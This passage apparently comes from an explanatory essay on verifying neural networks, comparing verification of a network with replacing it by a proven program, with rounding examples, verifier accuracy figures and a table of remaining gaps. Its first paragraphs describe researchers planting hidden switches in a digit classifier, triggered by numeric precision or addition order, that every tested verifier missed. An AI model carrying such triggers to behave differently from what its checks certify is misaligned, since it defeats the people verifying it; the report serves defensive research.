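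Szász and colleagues used sums like these as hidden switches. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that detects which number format the computer is using. One version was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit. Another switch depended on the order of addition, which varies with the software and hardware. When this version ran on a graphics processor in PyTorch, a popular software library, it was right 0.11% of the time if it processed one image at a time and 98.11% if it processed ten together.

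All eight verification tools tested, including one in three configurations, missed both the switch that responds to precision and the best-hidden switch that responds to order. The tools computed limits that were correct for the network in theory but did not hold for every way of running it.

These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. But a hidden switch is a concern if the AI or its owner is hostile. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the exact precision and order of operations and verifying that version, or using fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

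Researchers can also verify the code that runs the network, but rounding can make even a single step of that code behave incorrectly. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, divides x by |x| + 1, so its output should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.9374999 for a number very slightly above 15. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code. On average, they gave the right verdict for 11%, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

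### Which gaps replacement closes

An extracted program can avoid most of the rounding problem. The formula for the factory's pump has two multiplications and two additions in a fixed order. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding would change the result by far less than a trillionth, while the proof leaves a margin of 0.2. A decision tree only compares numbers with thresholds, and the binary adder from MIPS works with exact bits. Programs with long floating-point calculations still need careful analysis, and whole numbers can overflow, as they did in Lean's runtime.

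Replacement also removes the need to show that the network stays close to the program. The other gaps remain, and a new one appears.

| What can go wrong | If engineers verify the network | If they replace it with a proven program |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or the order of arithmetic changes the result | Hard to rule out | Often easy to rule out |
| Useful behaviour outside the specification disappears | No | Yes |
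| The specification leaves out a requirement | Yes | Yes |
| The checker accepts a false proof | Yes | Yes |
| Surrounding code or hardware fails | Yes | Yes |
| The model of the world is wrong | Yes | Yes |

Replacement can even add surrounding code that may fail, if the extracted program needs ready-made variables, as the Atari Pong tree did.

Ordinary testing can find many of the faults that proofs miss. The interfaces where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. The researchers built tests for these interfaces that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.
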